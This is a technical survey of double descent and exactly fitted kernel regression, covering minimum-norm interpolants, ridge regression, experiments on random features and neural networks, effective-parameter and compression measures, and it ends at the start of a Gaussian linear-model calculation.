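# Double descent in kernel interpolation: why predictors that fit their training data exactly can generalise, and what stability arguments show

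## Kernel regression, exact fitting and the double-descent curve

Kernel regression predicts a number from a list of measurements. It compares each new case with past cases whose answers are known, and combines those answers according to how similar the cases are. The method can fit its training data exactly, including measurement errors, and still predict well on new data, although textbooks usually advise against such an exact fit. Double descent is a closely related pattern. As a model gains parameters, its error on new data often falls, rises to a peak near the size at which the model can first fit every training example, and then falls again.

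### Test error, bias and variance

Regression starts from n training pairs (x_i, y_i), drawn independently from one unknown distribution. Each input x_i is a vector of d numbers (such as a house's floor area and age), and each label y_i is a single number (its price). The usual model is y = f*(x) + ε, where f* is the function we want to recover and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ². A learning method uses the training pairs to produce a predictor f̂, whose squared loss on a pair (x, y) is (y − f̂(x))². The average loss over the training pairs is the training error, and the expected loss on a new pair is the test error, or risk. Even f* has test error σ², because the noise in a new label is unpredictable.

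A different draw of training data would have given a different predictor. Averaging over such draws splits the expected test error at a point x into three terms:

E(y − f̂(x))² = σ² + (E f̂(x) − f*(x))² + Var f̂(x)

The term after the noise is the squared bias, which measures how far the average predictor is from the truth. The variance measures how much the predictor changes with the random choice of training examples and their noise. This decomposition is an algebraic identity, so it holds for every method, including those that fit their data exactly. The textbook "bias-variance tradeoff" adds the empirical claim that bias generally falls and variance rises as models get richer. Double descent is evidence against that claim but does not affect the decomposition.

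### Kernels and the function norm

A kernel K(x, x′) is a symmetric function that measures the similarity between two inputs. For any points x_1, …, x_n and any coefficients c_1, …, c_n, the double sum Σ c_i c_j K(x_i, x_j) must not be negative, so the kernel matrix K, the n by n table of similarities between training inputs, has no negative eigenvalues. Every kernel can be written as an inner product, K(x, x′) = ⟨Φ(x), Φ(x′)⟩, where the feature map Φ turns an input into a (possibly infinite) list of features. Kernel regression chooses among functions that are linear in those features, f(x) = ⟨w, Φ(x)⟩, and the norm ‖f‖ is the length of the shortest w that produces f.

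With the linear kernel, K(x, x′) = x·x′, the feature map leaves the input unchanged. The functions are f(x) = w·x, and the norm of f is the length of w, so a small norm means a gentle slope.

The Gaussian kernel is K(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/s²), where the bandwidth s sets how far apart two inputs can be and still count as similar. The kernel equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Its feature map sends x to the function K(·, x), a bump centred at x, so there are infinitely many features. A weighted sum of bumps, Σ c_i K(·, x_i), has squared norm Σ c_i c_j K(x_i, x_j), or cᵀKc in matrix form. The monograph *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) treats functions with smaller norms as smoother, so choosing a kernel means choosing what counts as smooth.

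Suppose two training points lie so close together that their Gaussian similarity is 0.99. The smallest-norm function that equals 1 at both points has squared norm 2/(1 + 0.99), about 1. If the function must instead equal 1 at one point and −1 at the other, its squared norm is 2/(1 − 0.99) = 200. Its coefficients are 100 and −100, so it is the sum of two tall bumps of opposite sign that almost cancel. Fitting very different labels at nearby points therefore requires a large norm, and noise in the labels produces such differences. The kernel matrix has eigenvalues 1.99 and 0.01. Their ratio, 199, is the matrix's condition number, which measures how strongly errors in the labels can be amplified.

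### The minimum-norm interpolant

Fitting every training label exactly is called interpolation, and usually more than one function does it. Adding any function that is zero at all n training inputs to an interpolating function gives another interpolating function. For a linear model with p features and p > n, Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, note that the exact solutions fill an affine space of dimension p − n. The standard choice is the interpolant with the smallest norm.

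That choice is unique, and a short projection argument proves it. Split any interpolating f into a part g built from the training bumps K(·, x_1), …, K(·, x_n) and a remainder h orthogonal to all of them. In these spaces the value of a function at x_i equals its inner product with the bump at x_i, so h is zero at every training input. Dropping h therefore leaves the fit intact, and it lowers the norm unless h was zero already. What survives has the form

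f(x) = Σ c_i K(x, x_i)

and the requirement f(x_i) = y_i for every i becomes the linear system Kc = y. When K is invertible, c = K⁻¹y and there is nothing left to choose.

K can also be singular, for instance when two training inputs coincide, or when a linear kernel has fewer features than there are examples. Some sets of labels then admit no exact fit, such as those that give different values to the same input. The coefficient vector is then c = K†y, where the pseudoinverse K† inverts K along the directions with nonzero eigenvalues and ignores the others. This gives the smallest-norm function among those with the lowest training error. Other coefficient vectors can represent the same function. If Ku = 0, adding u to c leaves the function unchanged, because the squared norm of the difference is uᵀKu = 0. Interpolants that are different functions differ by a function that vanishes on the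 training inputs.

Rangamani, Rosasco and Poggio (2020) show how much the choice of exact fit matters with a simulation in *For interpolating kernel machines, minimizing the norm of the ERM solution* (ERM, empirical risk minimisation, means minimising the training error). They generated noiseless labels y = w·x from 200 examples in 1,000 dimensions, found the minimum-norm solution, and then moved away from it in directions that left the training error at zero. Test error rose steadily with the distance moved. The true w also fits these labels and has zero test error, so the minimum-norm solution is not the best exact fit, but the learner has no way of finding the true w.

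Gradient descent on the squared training error also converges to the minimum-norm interpolant if it starts at w = 0 and the step size is small enough, even though the error has no term that favours a small norm. Each step changes w by a combination of the training feature vectors Φ(x_1), …, Φ(x_n), so w stays in their span. By the projection argument, that span contains exactly one interpolant, the one of minimum norm. If w starts with a component orthogonal to the span, that component never changes. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) adds that a small penalty λ on the squared norm removes the dependence on the starting point and brings the limit to within order λ of the minimum-norm solution.

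Gradient descent converges much faster in some directions than in others. In the two-point example, with step size 0.25 on the summed squared error, it fits the part that the two labels share almost completely in a single step. After 100 steps, about 61% of the disagreement between the labels is still unfitted, so stopping early in effect discounts that disagreement.

Ridge regression does this openly. It minimises Σ (f(x_i) − y_i)² + λ‖f‖², and the solution is the same formula with one change:

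c = (K + λI)⁻¹y

(If the objective averages the squared errors instead of summing them, nλ replaces λ.) Along a direction where K has eigenvalue s, exact fitting multiplies the labels by 1/s and ridge regression multiplies them by 1/(s + λ). With λ = 0.1, two nearby training points labelled 1 and 1 get fitted values of about 0.95, while the same points labelled 1 and −1 get about 0.09 and −0.09. As λ shrinks to zero, the ridge solution approaches the minimum-norm solution, which statisticians therefore also call "ridgeless".

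### The U-shaped curve and the double-descent curve

The classical picture plots test error against the size of the model and gets a U. Small models miss real structure and have high bias, large ones chase noise and have high variance, and the best model sits in between. *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, the standard textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, draws the corollary that "a model with zero training error is overfit to the training data". (Hastie later worked on the ridgeless paper above.)

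Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019) quoted that line in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* and extended the plot to the right. In their curve, the right arm of the familiar U rises to a peak at the interpolation threshold, where a model first has enough freedom to fit all n training labels. Beyond the threshold, every model in the plot has zero training error, and test error falls again.

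For a model that is linear in p features, fitting n labels means solving n equations in p unknowns, so the threshold normally falls at p = n, or γ = 1, where γ = p/n is the number of features per example. At that point there is only one exact fit, so there is no alternative with smaller coefficients. The square system is usually close to singular in some direction, and the solution amplifies any noise in that direction. Adding more features allows many exact fits. Hastie and colleagues give the intuition that the same labels can then be matched using more and smaller coefficients, so the norm of the solution tends to fall.

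In *Double Descent in Quantum Kernel Ridge Regression*, Kamisoyama, Nagano and Terashi (2026) illustrate the sequence with ordinary polynomial regression before turning to quantum circuits. Their 20 training points come from a polynomial of degree 3 plus noise. A model with one parameter underfits, and one with three does well. With 20 parameters, the curve passes through every point but swings wildly between them. With 1,000, it still passes through every point, and its test error is low again. They also warn that a peak does not guarantee that the second dip goes lower than the first. The best model on a double-descent curve can therefore still be a small one.

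The same peak appears when the model stays fixed and the amount of data changes. In *The Shape of Learning Curves*, Viering and Loog (2021) distinguish feature curves, which fix the number of training examples n and vary the number of features p, from learning curves, which fix p and vary n. The peak depends on the ratio of p to n, so a learning curve can also cross the threshold, and more data makes the predictions worse as n approaches p from below.

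### What needs explaining

Exact fitting as such is old and respectable. If the labels carry no noise, because they come from a very accurate instrument or a deterministic computer simulation, there is no reason to miss any of them. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* gives a whole chapter to this case, which engineers know as emulation, and proves a bound for it. If f* belongs to the kernel's function space, then at every point x

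|f*(x) − f̂(x)| ≤ ‖f*‖ · √(K(x, x) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹k(x))

where k(x) is the list of similarities between x and the training inputs. The square root depends only on where the inputs lie, and it shrinks as they crowd around x. Belkin and colleagues prove a bound in the same spirit for random inputs, and they say plainly that it covers noiseless data only.

The prediction f̂(x) is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights w(x) = K⁻¹k(x). When the labels are noisy, it is therefore the sum of two interpolants, one through the true values f*(x_i) and one through the noise ε_i. The bound above covers the first. The second adds σ² Σ w_i(x)² to the test error at x, for given training inputs. At a training input x_j, the weight is 1 on label j and 0 on the others, so the sum of squared weights is 1 and the added error is the full noise variance σ². Exact fitting is harmless only if the sum of squared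 weights is close to zero at nearly all other points.

Fitting the data exactly does not ensure that the sum of squared weights is small. A predictor that copies the label of the nearest training example also fits exactly, but its sum is 1 everywhere, so label noise adds σ² to its expected squared error on every prediction. Near the interpolation threshold the sum can be far larger than 1, which produces the peak in the double-descent curve. The questions are when the minimum-norm interpolant of noisy labels makes the sum small, and how we could tell that it has.

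### Where a kernel has a threshold

A fixed Gaussian kernel has no interpolation threshold in its number of parameters. Rangamani and colleagues cite Micchelli's 1986 theorem that the Gaussian kernel matrix is invertible for any set of distinct points. The kernel can therefore fit any labels on those points exactly, however many there are. It has infinitely many features, so it is always to the right of the double-descent peak.

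Using a finite number of features is one way to produce a threshold. Belkin and colleagues used random Fourier features, which are N waves with randomly drawn frequencies. They fitted the coefficients by least squares, choosing those with the smallest norm when N exceeded n. The threshold is at N = n. As N grows, these models approach the Gaussian kernel model, which is the limit at the far right of the curve.

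The other way is to vary the sample size n relative to the input dimension d. A linear kernel has a matrix of rank at most d, so it cannot fit arbitrary labels once n exceeds d, and the threshold is at n = d. A Gaussian kernel matrix stays invertible on both sides of this threshold, so the training error is zero throughout. But its smallest eigenvalues can still change considerably as n grows relative to d, so the test error may have peaks.

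### Sightings before 2019

Researchers observed the peak three decades before Belkin and colleagues named it in 2019. Belkin and colleagues suggested that earlier researchers had overlooked it, partly because classical linear statistics fixes a small set of features in advance and partly because regularisation flattens the peak. Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020) responded in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* by listing researchers who had noticed it. Vallet, Cailton and Refregier saw it in 1989, in learning curves for minimum-norm linear classifiers on artificial data, and found that regularisation helped. A year later Opper and co-workers gave the first theory, proving for certain settings with very many features that the solution improves as n moves away from p in either direction. In 1998 Raudys and Duin analysed finite samples and traced the peak to small, badly estimated eigenvalues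 of the covariance matrix, which the method then inverts. The same year Skurichina and Duin showed that adding random features to a model at the peak could improve it, and in 2000 Duin published feature curves on real data similar to those that later became famous. Most of this work concerned a single method, linear regression with the pseudoinverse used as a classifier. Loog and colleagues acknowledge that Belkin and colleagues covered a much wider range of cases, including two-layer neural networks and random forests.

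## Experiments with exactly fitted models

The first experiments on exact fitting with kernels were at the far right of the double-descent curve, where there are infinitely many features and no visible peak. In *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018) fitted kernel machines exactly to six real datasets and measured their error on new cases. They did this because neural networks can fit even random labels perfectly and yet classify new images well, and one possible explanation was the networks' depth. Kernel machines have no depth and can be fitted exactly by solving one linear system, so finding the same behaviour in them would count against that explanation.

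### Kernel machines with zero training error

Three of the datasets contain images: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories, here turned to greyscale) and SVHN (house numbers). TIMIT and HINT-S contain speech, and 20 Newsgroups contains text. Belkin, Ma and Mandal gave each class its own 0-or-1 output and fitted the outputs with two kernels, the Gaussian and the Laplacian, exp(−‖x − x′‖/σ). The Laplacian has a sharp point at its centre where the Gaussian is rounded, so its functions can be rougher. They chose each bandwidth σ by cross-validation on a small subsample, so the kernels already suited the data before the exact fitting began.

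They solved Kc = y directly and also approached the same solution gradually with an accelerated form of gradient descent. The gradual runs indicate how much stopping early would have reduced the test error. In the table, "stopped" is the lowest of the test errors measured after 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 passes through the data, and all figures are percentages of misclassified test cases.

| Dataset | Gaussian, exact | Gaussian, stopped | Laplacian, exact | Laplacian, stopped |
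|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.24 | 1.21 | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| CIFAR-10 | 51.56 | 50.74 | 48.75 | 48.79 |
| SVHN (20,000 examples) | 24.30 | 23.82 | 23.54 | 23.47 |
| TIMIT (50,000 examples) | 36.61 | 36.56 | 36.51 | 36.50 |
| HINT-S (20,000 examples) | 13.67 | 13.10 | 12.65 | 12.67 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 38.75 | 36.15 | 33.95 | 34.20 |

Choosing the stopping point by test error gives early stopping an advantage it would not have in practice. Even so, early stopping beat the exact fit by more than one percentage point only once, for the Gaussian kernel on 20 Newsgroups. With the Laplacian kernel, the exact fit was never more than 0.1 points worse than the best stopped version. The exact fits did well compared with the same kernels with regularisation. An error near 50% on CIFAR-10 shows real learning, since guessing gives 90%, but this classifier would still be a poor choice for photographs.

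If the labels were all correct, none of this would be very surprising, because the noiseless theory already covers exact fits. So the authors replaced a fraction ε of the labels with random ones. Consider a classifier with error e on the original labels. If its predictions stay the same, its error on the corrupted labels is

(1 − ε)e + ε(k − 1)/k

where k is the number of classes, because a random label disagrees with any given prediction with probability (k − 1)/k. For MNIST with ε = 10%, that comes to 0.9e + 9%. Any error above this figure is the price of having fitted wrong labels during training. The next table applies the formula to the measurements that Belkin, Ma and Mandal made with 15,000 training images.

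| Method | Error, original labels | Expected if predictions stayed the same | Measured, 10% random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, exact | 2.07 | 10.9 | 12.16 |
| Laplacian, exact | 2.39 | 11.2 | 11.41 |
| Nearest neighbour | 4.60 | 13.1 | 21.21 |
| Five nearest neighbours | 4.32 | 12.9 | 13.06 |

Label noise raises the nearest-neighbour classifier's error twice, once through wrong test labels and again through the wrong training labels it copies. The kernel machines also reproduce every wrong training label, but these labels mostly affect predictions near the mislabelled images. They raise the Laplacian kernel's error by about 0.3 points and the Gaussian's by 1.3. A vote among five neighbours limits the effect of wrong training labels about as well, but it does not fit the training data exactly.

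With only 500 training images, the same calculation shows that fitting exactly raises the error by 1.9 points for the Laplacian kernel and 3.6 for the Gaussian. From 3,000 images upwards, the increase for the Gaussian stays between 1.3 and 1.6 points, and the measurements don't show whether it would ever reach zero. Counting misclassifications also makes exact fits look somewhat better, because noise changes a predicted class only if it raises a wrong output above the right one, whereas every disturbance affects the squared error.

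The experiments also used artificial data, because the lowest attainable error on real data is unknown. In one artificial set, two classes in 50 dimensions differed only in their first coordinate, with centres two standard deviations apart. The best possible classifier errs about 15.9% of the time on this set, and the accuracy of the interpolants stayed within 5% of the optimum even with added label noise. Label noise reached 80% on both this set and MNIST. At that level, the best possible error on MNIST is about 72%, compared with 90% for guessing, and the interpolants still performed well above chance.

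The Gaussian kernel needed far more computation than the Laplacian kernel to fit noise. On MNIST, the Laplacian kernel took 4 passes through the data to fit the original labels and 7 to fit purely random ones, while the Gaussian kernel took 20 and 873. On SVHN, the figures were 8 and 21 for the Laplacian and 46 and 1,066 for the Gaussian. Yet the two kernels had similar test errors, with and without noise. Good prediction therefore cannot depend on noise being hard for the training procedure to fit, since the Laplacian kernel fitted it easily.

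### How fast the norm must grow

Standard guarantees for kernel methods rely on the norm. A typical one bounds the gap between training error and test error by an expression of the form

C₁ + C₂ ‖f‖^α / n^β

with fixed positive exponents. More data makes the second term shrink, provided that the norm of the fitted function grows slowly enough. Belkin, Ma and Mandal proved that for the Gaussian kernel and noisy labels it cannot. Let the inputs lie in a bounded region of d-dimensional space and let the labels be +1 or −1, with some real randomness left in the label once the input is known. Then with high probability every function in the kernel's space that fits all n labels exactly has

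‖f‖ > A exp(B n^(1/d))

for some positive constants A and B. The theorem also covers functions that merely classify every training example correctly, if they do so by a fixed margin on a fixed share of the examples.

The proof counts how many label patterns functions of limited norm can produce. Take all functions with norm below R. Their fat-shattering dimension V is the largest number of points at which they can realise every pattern of high and low values, with a gap of at least γ between high and low. For the Gaussian kernel, V grows very slowly with R, no faster than (log(R/γ))^d. A classical result limits the difference between training loss and expected loss, for all these functions at once, to about C₁γ + C₂√(V/n). Suppose one of them fits every noisy label. Its training loss is zero, but its expected loss is at least some positive constant, because nobody can predict the noise in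 new labels. The difference is therefore at least that constant, so V must be at least proportional to n. Combining this with the upper bound on V gives (log(R/γ))^d ≥ constant · n, and solving for R gives the theorem.

Since exp(B n^(1/d)) eventually outgrows every power of n, the guarantee above places no limit on the error once n is large enough. The lower bound also applies to the minimum-norm interpolant, so choosing that one does not help. A few known bounds depend only on the logarithm of the norm, but they require an accuracy parameter above zero, which excludes exact fits. Constants matter too. An interpolant has zero training error, so a bound on the gap between training and test error is a bound on the test error itself. For MNIST with 80% corruption, that bound would have to fall between 72% and 90% to be useful.

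The theorem is asymptotic, and the growth it guarantees in the norm depends heavily on the dimension d. With d = 2, going from 100 to 10,000 examples raises n^(1/d) from 10 to 100. With d = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, the same increase raises it from about 1.006 to 1.012. Taken at face value, the formula guarantees almost no growth at any realistic sample size, though images that vary in far fewer than 784 ways may behave like lower-dimensional data. In high dimensions, the measurements are therefore better evidence than the theorem. On an artificial dataset with well-separated classes, replacing 1% of the labels raised the norm more than tenfold, while accuracy stayed close to the best attainable.

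### Sweeping the number of random features

In their 2019 double-descent experiments, Belkin and colleagues again looked to the norm for an explanation. They fitted 10,000 MNIST images with random Fourier features, which are randomly drawn waves that approximate a Gaussian kernel. They varied the number of features N from far below 10,000 to far above it.

For small N, the test error followed the familiar U-shaped curve. At N = 10,000 the training error reached zero, and the classifier had "no predictive ability", which for ten classes means an error near 90%. The norm of the coefficients also peaked there. With more features, both the norm and the test error fell, and the error dropped below the lowest point of the U. The full Gaussian kernel machine had a lower test error than the model at every finite N. The 2018 experiments used the same kernel and bandwidth and recorded errors of 2.64%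 with 7,500 images and 2.07% with 15,000, so the full machine's error with 10,000 images should lie between those figures. Models that all fit the same 10,000 images exactly therefore ranged in test accuracy from about 10% to about 98%.

In a smaller example, Belkin and colleagues fitted a function of one variable to ten points, using random ReLU features, each of which is zero up to some point and then rises linearly. The norm, rescaled for the number of features, was about 695 with 40 features and about 159 with 4,000, and the curve with 4,000 looked much smoother. They proposed that this fall in the norm also produces the second descent, because small norm goes with accurate prediction on these datasets.

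This is compatible with the earlier finding that a tenfold larger norm could leave accuracy almost unchanged, because the two experiments make different comparisons. In the feature sweep, the labels stay fixed and the norm is used to compare different exact fits to them. In the noise experiment, the labels change, so any exact fit needs a larger norm than before. The norm can therefore be informative in the first comparison and nearly useless in the second, and a guarantee that depends only on the norm and n cannot distinguish the two cases.

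Each random-feature curve comes from a single run, which the paper justifies by reporting that the results were highly consistent. The curves had the same shape on CIFAR-10, SVHN, TIMIT and 20 Newsgroups. For ReLU features on SVHN, the computation needed a ridge penalty of 0.000004 to stay stable near the threshold, which suggests that the problem becomes badly conditioned there.

They also trained neural networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST images. With ten outputs per image, there are 40,000 numbers to fit, and the threshold came at about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units. Small networks often get stuck in poor solutions, so below the threshold each network started from the trained weights of the next smaller one. Without this step the results varied much more, but the double descent was still visible.

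### Networks, training time and more data

Later experiments used modern image and translation networks. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet18s, a standard 18-layer image network, at many widths, with up to the usual 64 filters in the first layer and later layers scaled in proportion. On CIFAR-10, with 15% of the labels replaced by wrong ones and 4,000 passes through the data, test error fell as width increased, rose to a peak where the networks could just fit the training set, and then fell again.

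On CIFAR-10 with its original labels, the ResNet18s showed only a plateau near the threshold, and this plateau grew into a peak as label noise increased. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, there was a peak even without added noise. Anything that made the training set harder to fit moved both the threshold and the peak towards larger networks. This included more label noise, more data, and data augmentation, which here means training on randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the images.

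A parameter count cannot capture such shifts, so Nakkiran and colleagues defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples n on which its average training error stays below a small ε. This number depends on the network, the data and the length of training. They hypothesised that increasing it lowers test error when it is well below or well above the actual number of examples, but can lower or raise test error in the critical zone, where the two numbers are close. They used ε = 0.1 and admitted that they had no principled way to choose ε or the width of the critical zone. The hypothesis organises the results well, but it predicts only where test error may rise, not by how much.

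It did suggest a new experiment, because longer training increases effective complexity and a large network should therefore cross the threshold while it trains. When large ResNet18s were trained with label noise, their test error fell, rose and then fell again during training. Medium-sized networks, which could only just fit the data by the end, had a U-shaped test error curve and did best when stopped early. The smallest networks kept improving throughout. In the paper's summary of results, every peak in test error over training time occurs with added label noise.

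Adding data can also push a model that was above the threshold into the critical zone. Nakkiran and colleagues trained Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to translate German into English. For some model sizes, training on 18,000 samples gave worse test loss than training on 4,000. The effect was milder in image networks near the threshold, where four times as much data brought no improvement. A random-feature model, which is not a deep network, showed the same effect on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), and its peak followed the line where the number of features equals the number of examples.

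Most of these effects disappear if training stops at the best moment. The one reported exception is a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100 without label noise, where test error still peaked as network width increased. More data never hurt in these experiments under optimal stopping. The peak therefore matters little to practitioners who already stop early.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) shows double descent in a ResNet18 and a linear model, and argues that the same explanation should apply to both. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) examines double descent in diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise step by step. For these models, a perfect fit is a failure by definition, because the function that exactly minimises the training loss would only reproduce the training images.

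### Two ways of adding parameters

The main challenge to the 2019 experiments concerns their horizontal axis. In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) reproduced the experiments on trees, boosting and random features, and argued that each experiment changes how it adds parameters exactly where the second descent begins.

A decision tree sorts cases into leaves and predicts the average label in each leaf. Belkin and colleagues first increased the number of leaves in one tree. A tree cannot have more leaves than training examples, so after reaching that limit they added parameters by averaging more full-sized trees. Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately. With the number of trees fixed, test error followed a U-shaped or L-shaped curve as leaves increased. With the number of leaves fixed, it fell as trees increased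 and then levelled off. Double descent appeared only when they joined the two curves, and they could move or remove the peak by switching earlier from adding leaves to adding trees.

In the random-feature model there is no such visible switch, because N simply keeps growing. Finding one takes some linear algebra. Put the features of the n training examples in a table Φ with n rows and N columns, where N > n. Its singular value decomposition is Φ = UDVᵀ, where D is diagonal and holds the n singular values. The columns of V are the n directions in feature space along which the training examples differ. The minimum-norm coefficients are

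β = V D⁻¹ Uᵀ y

We can replace the N original features φ(x) with n new ones, b(x) = Vᵀφ(x). On the training examples, these form a square matrix B = UD, and ordinary least squares predicts b(x)ᵀB⁻¹y = φ(x)ᵀV D⁻¹Uᵀy, which is again the minimum-norm prediction. However large N becomes, the method fits n coefficients to n labels. The extra features affect only the n directions, which the method computes from the inputs alone.

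Curth and colleagues therefore split N into m, the number of directions fitted, and N − m excess features, which only improve those directions. The directions are taken in order of how much the training data vary along them. In the original sweep, m rises with N until it reaches n, with no excess, and then stays at n while the excess grows. Varying m and the excess separately gave the same result as with trees. Test error followed a U as m increased with the excess fixed, and it fell and flattened as the excess increased with m fixed. By switching between increasing m and increasing the excess at different points, they could move the peak away from N = n or create several peaks. A second descent could even occur in models that never fit their training data exactly.

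### Counting effective parameters on test inputs

If raw parameters of different kinds have such different effects, a better measure of complexity should put all the models on one axis. Curth and colleagues built one from the weights w(x) that each method gives the training labels when it predicts at x. The effective number of parameters on a set of inputs is

p_eff = n × (average over those inputs of Σ w_i(x)²)

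For ordinary linear regression with p < n features, p_eff measured at the training inputs equals p, which explains the name. For a method that averages the labels of the k nearest neighbours, p_eff is n/k.

At the training inputs, the measure is the same for every interpolant, because the squared weights at each input sum to 1 and so p_eff = n. Classical statisticians often measured error at the original inputs with freshly drawn labels, so they would have missed the second descent for the same reason. An interpolant returns the old label and the new label has its own noise, so the expected squared difference is 2σ² however many features the model has.

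At new inputs, p_eff can be far larger than n. For the earlier pair of training points with Gaussian similarity 0.99, a prediction one bandwidth further along the same line has weights of about 3.66 and −3.33. Their squares sum to about 24, so p_eff is about 49, even though the model has only two coefficients. Here p_eff measures how strongly the prediction reacts to noise in the labels and is no longer a count of anything.

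Curth and colleagues computed p_eff on test inputs for the 2019 experiments and found that it rose up to the threshold and never increased after that. When they plotted test error against p_eff, the points from below the threshold in the random-feature model formed a U-shaped curve. The points from above the threshold, which had made up the second descent, went back towards smaller p_eff and lay on similar curves. Adding features past N = n reduced complexity by this measure, and test error also fell.

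The fold follows partly from the choice of axes. Averaged over the test inputs, label noise adds exactly σ² p_eff/n to the error, so the new horizontal axis is proportional to one component of the vertical axis. Wherever noise dominates the error, the plot must be a rising line. Still, for linear methods p_eff depends only on the inputs and can be computed without the labels. That it follows the peak on real images is good evidence that the peak consists largely of amplified noise or of structure that the model treats as noise. Why the weights become so large near N = n remains an open question.

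Belkin and colleagues' paper already answers part of the criticism. They stated that capacity in their plots means the number of parameters, and they attributed the second descent to exact fits of smaller norm. Their explanation doesn't require the fitted function to become more complex as N grows. They also described the axis in their tree experiment as a hybrid, so the criticism of that experiment mostly elaborates on something they had disclosed. The random-feature sweep is harder to dismiss as an artefact. The experimenter changes only N and always chooses the fit with the smallest training error and, among those, the smallest norm. Anyone who adds features in this way will get the peak, whichever axis is best for plotting it.

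Moving the peak also requires a different method. With m below n, the model discards the directions along which the training data vary least. These directions have the smallest singular values, and exact fitting amplifies noise most along them. Discarding them is a form of regularisation, and a well-tuned ridge penalty can also remove the peak. The moved peaks therefore show that the equality N = n does not itself cause the peak, and they are what we would expect if small singular values cause it. Curth and colleagues call their account complementary to theories based on conditioning, and report that excess features make the table of fitted directions better conditioned. They make no claim about deep networks.

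### Compression and other measures

Several other measures of complexity have been proposed, and some fail even for linear regression, the simplest case. Other researchers had applied one of these, an effective-parameter count based on the curvature of the training loss, to neural networks. Curth and colleagues point out that in linear regression this count does not fall once p exceeds n, so it cannot explain the second descent there. They also cite a study of random forests in which Rademacher complexity (a measure of how well a class of functions can fit random labels) was no lower for a forest than for a single tree, although forests predict better.

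A newer proposal is to measure a trained model's complexity by the length of its shortest description. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* argues that in the second descent larger models reach similar training error but can be more compressible, and that PAC-Bayes bounds, a family of guarantees that are tighter for models with shorter descriptions, can track the double descent curve. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) starts from the theory of coding data whose distribution is unknown.

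The basic argument is short. A predictor with true error rate R classifies n independent examples perfectly with probability (1 − R)ⁿ. Fix a code for predictors before seeing the data, and add up these probabilities over every predictor it can describe. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, a perfectly fitting predictor with a description of L bits satisfies

R ≤ 1 − exp(−(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n)

A short description therefore guarantees a low error, but noise takes many bits to describe. In the MNIST experiment with 10% random labels, a predictor that reproduces every training label has to encode which labels are wrong and what their values are, which takes about 0.72 bits per example on average by a standard entropy calculation. With L = 0.72n the bound is about 39%, and more data does not lower it. The Gaussian interpolant's measured error was 12%. A compressed version of the model that ignores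 the wrong labels can have a much better bound, but that bound applies to the compressed version, which no longer fits the data exactly. Compression may well rank models correctly along the curve, but in this form it cannot explain why fitting the noise raises an interpolant's error so little.

### Why a sweep cannot identify the cause

A sweep over model size can show that test error peaks for a particular method and dataset, and at what size. Nakkiran and colleagues repeated the sweep while varying augmentation and label noise, and their results are good evidence that the peak moves with the model size at which the training set can be fitted. The cause of the peak is harder to identify from sweeps because several quantities change together. In the random-feature model, as N approaches n, the norm of the solution rises, the smallest singular value of Φ shrinks and p_eff on test inputs grows.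 All three trends reverse after the threshold, so a plot of test error against N is equally consistent with an explanation based on any of them.

The height of the peak in test error also differs between datasets. The same family of ResNet18s, trained the same way without added label noise, gave a plateau on CIFAR-10 and a peak on CIFAR-100. The height depends on how much of the labels the model must treat as noise and how strongly the fit amplifies that noise. The amount of noise is unknown for real image datasets, but in a linear model with random inputs, an experimenter can set it and calculate the amplification exactly.

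## Exact calculations of the peak in linear and random-feature models

Suppose two training inputs in the plane, (1, 0) and (cos 0.1, sin 0.1), have labels 1 and −1. The inputs' directions differ by only about six degrees. The only linear function w·x that fits both labels has w = (1, −19.98), and it predicts about −20 at (0, 1). The kernel matrix of the two inputs has eigenvalues 1.995 and 0.005. Because the labels have opposite signs, the label vector (1, −1) lies along the eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.005, and computing the exact fit's coefficients multiplies it by 1/0.005 = 200.

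Now suppose we give each training input its own extra coordinate, equal to 1. The inputs become (1, 0, 1, 0) and (cos 0.1, sin 0.1, 0, 1). Their inner product stays the same and each squared length rises by 1, so the kernel matrix changes from K to K + I. The minimum-norm fit now has coefficients (K + I)⁻¹y, about 0.995 and −0.995. It still fits both labels exactly, but it predicts about −0.10 at (0, 1, 0, 0).

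Ridge regression on the original two coordinates, with penalty λ = 1, has the same coefficients and also predicts −0.10 at (0, 1). The two methods differ only at the training inputs, where ridge regression gives 0.005 and −0.005 and misses the labels almost completely. With the extra coordinates, the fit gets the same 0.005 from the shared coordinates and the remaining 0.995 from the private one. A new input has zeros in the private coordinates, so that part of the fit has no effect on it. (Whether −0.10 is a better prediction than −20 depends on the truth. It is better if the disagreement between the labels is noise, and worse if the true function really is that steep.)

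In practice, training examples share features, but when there are many random features, each training input still has a part that the others do not share. The length of that part determines how strongly the fit amplifies noise.

### The Gaussian model at finite sample size

Let each input x have p independent standard normal coordinates, and let y = x·β + ε, where β has squared length r² and the noise ε has variance σ². Let X be the matrix whose rows are the n training inputs. Because the coordinates are independent with variance 1, the excess risk of an estimate β̂ over the best possible predictor is the squared distance ‖β̂ − β‖².

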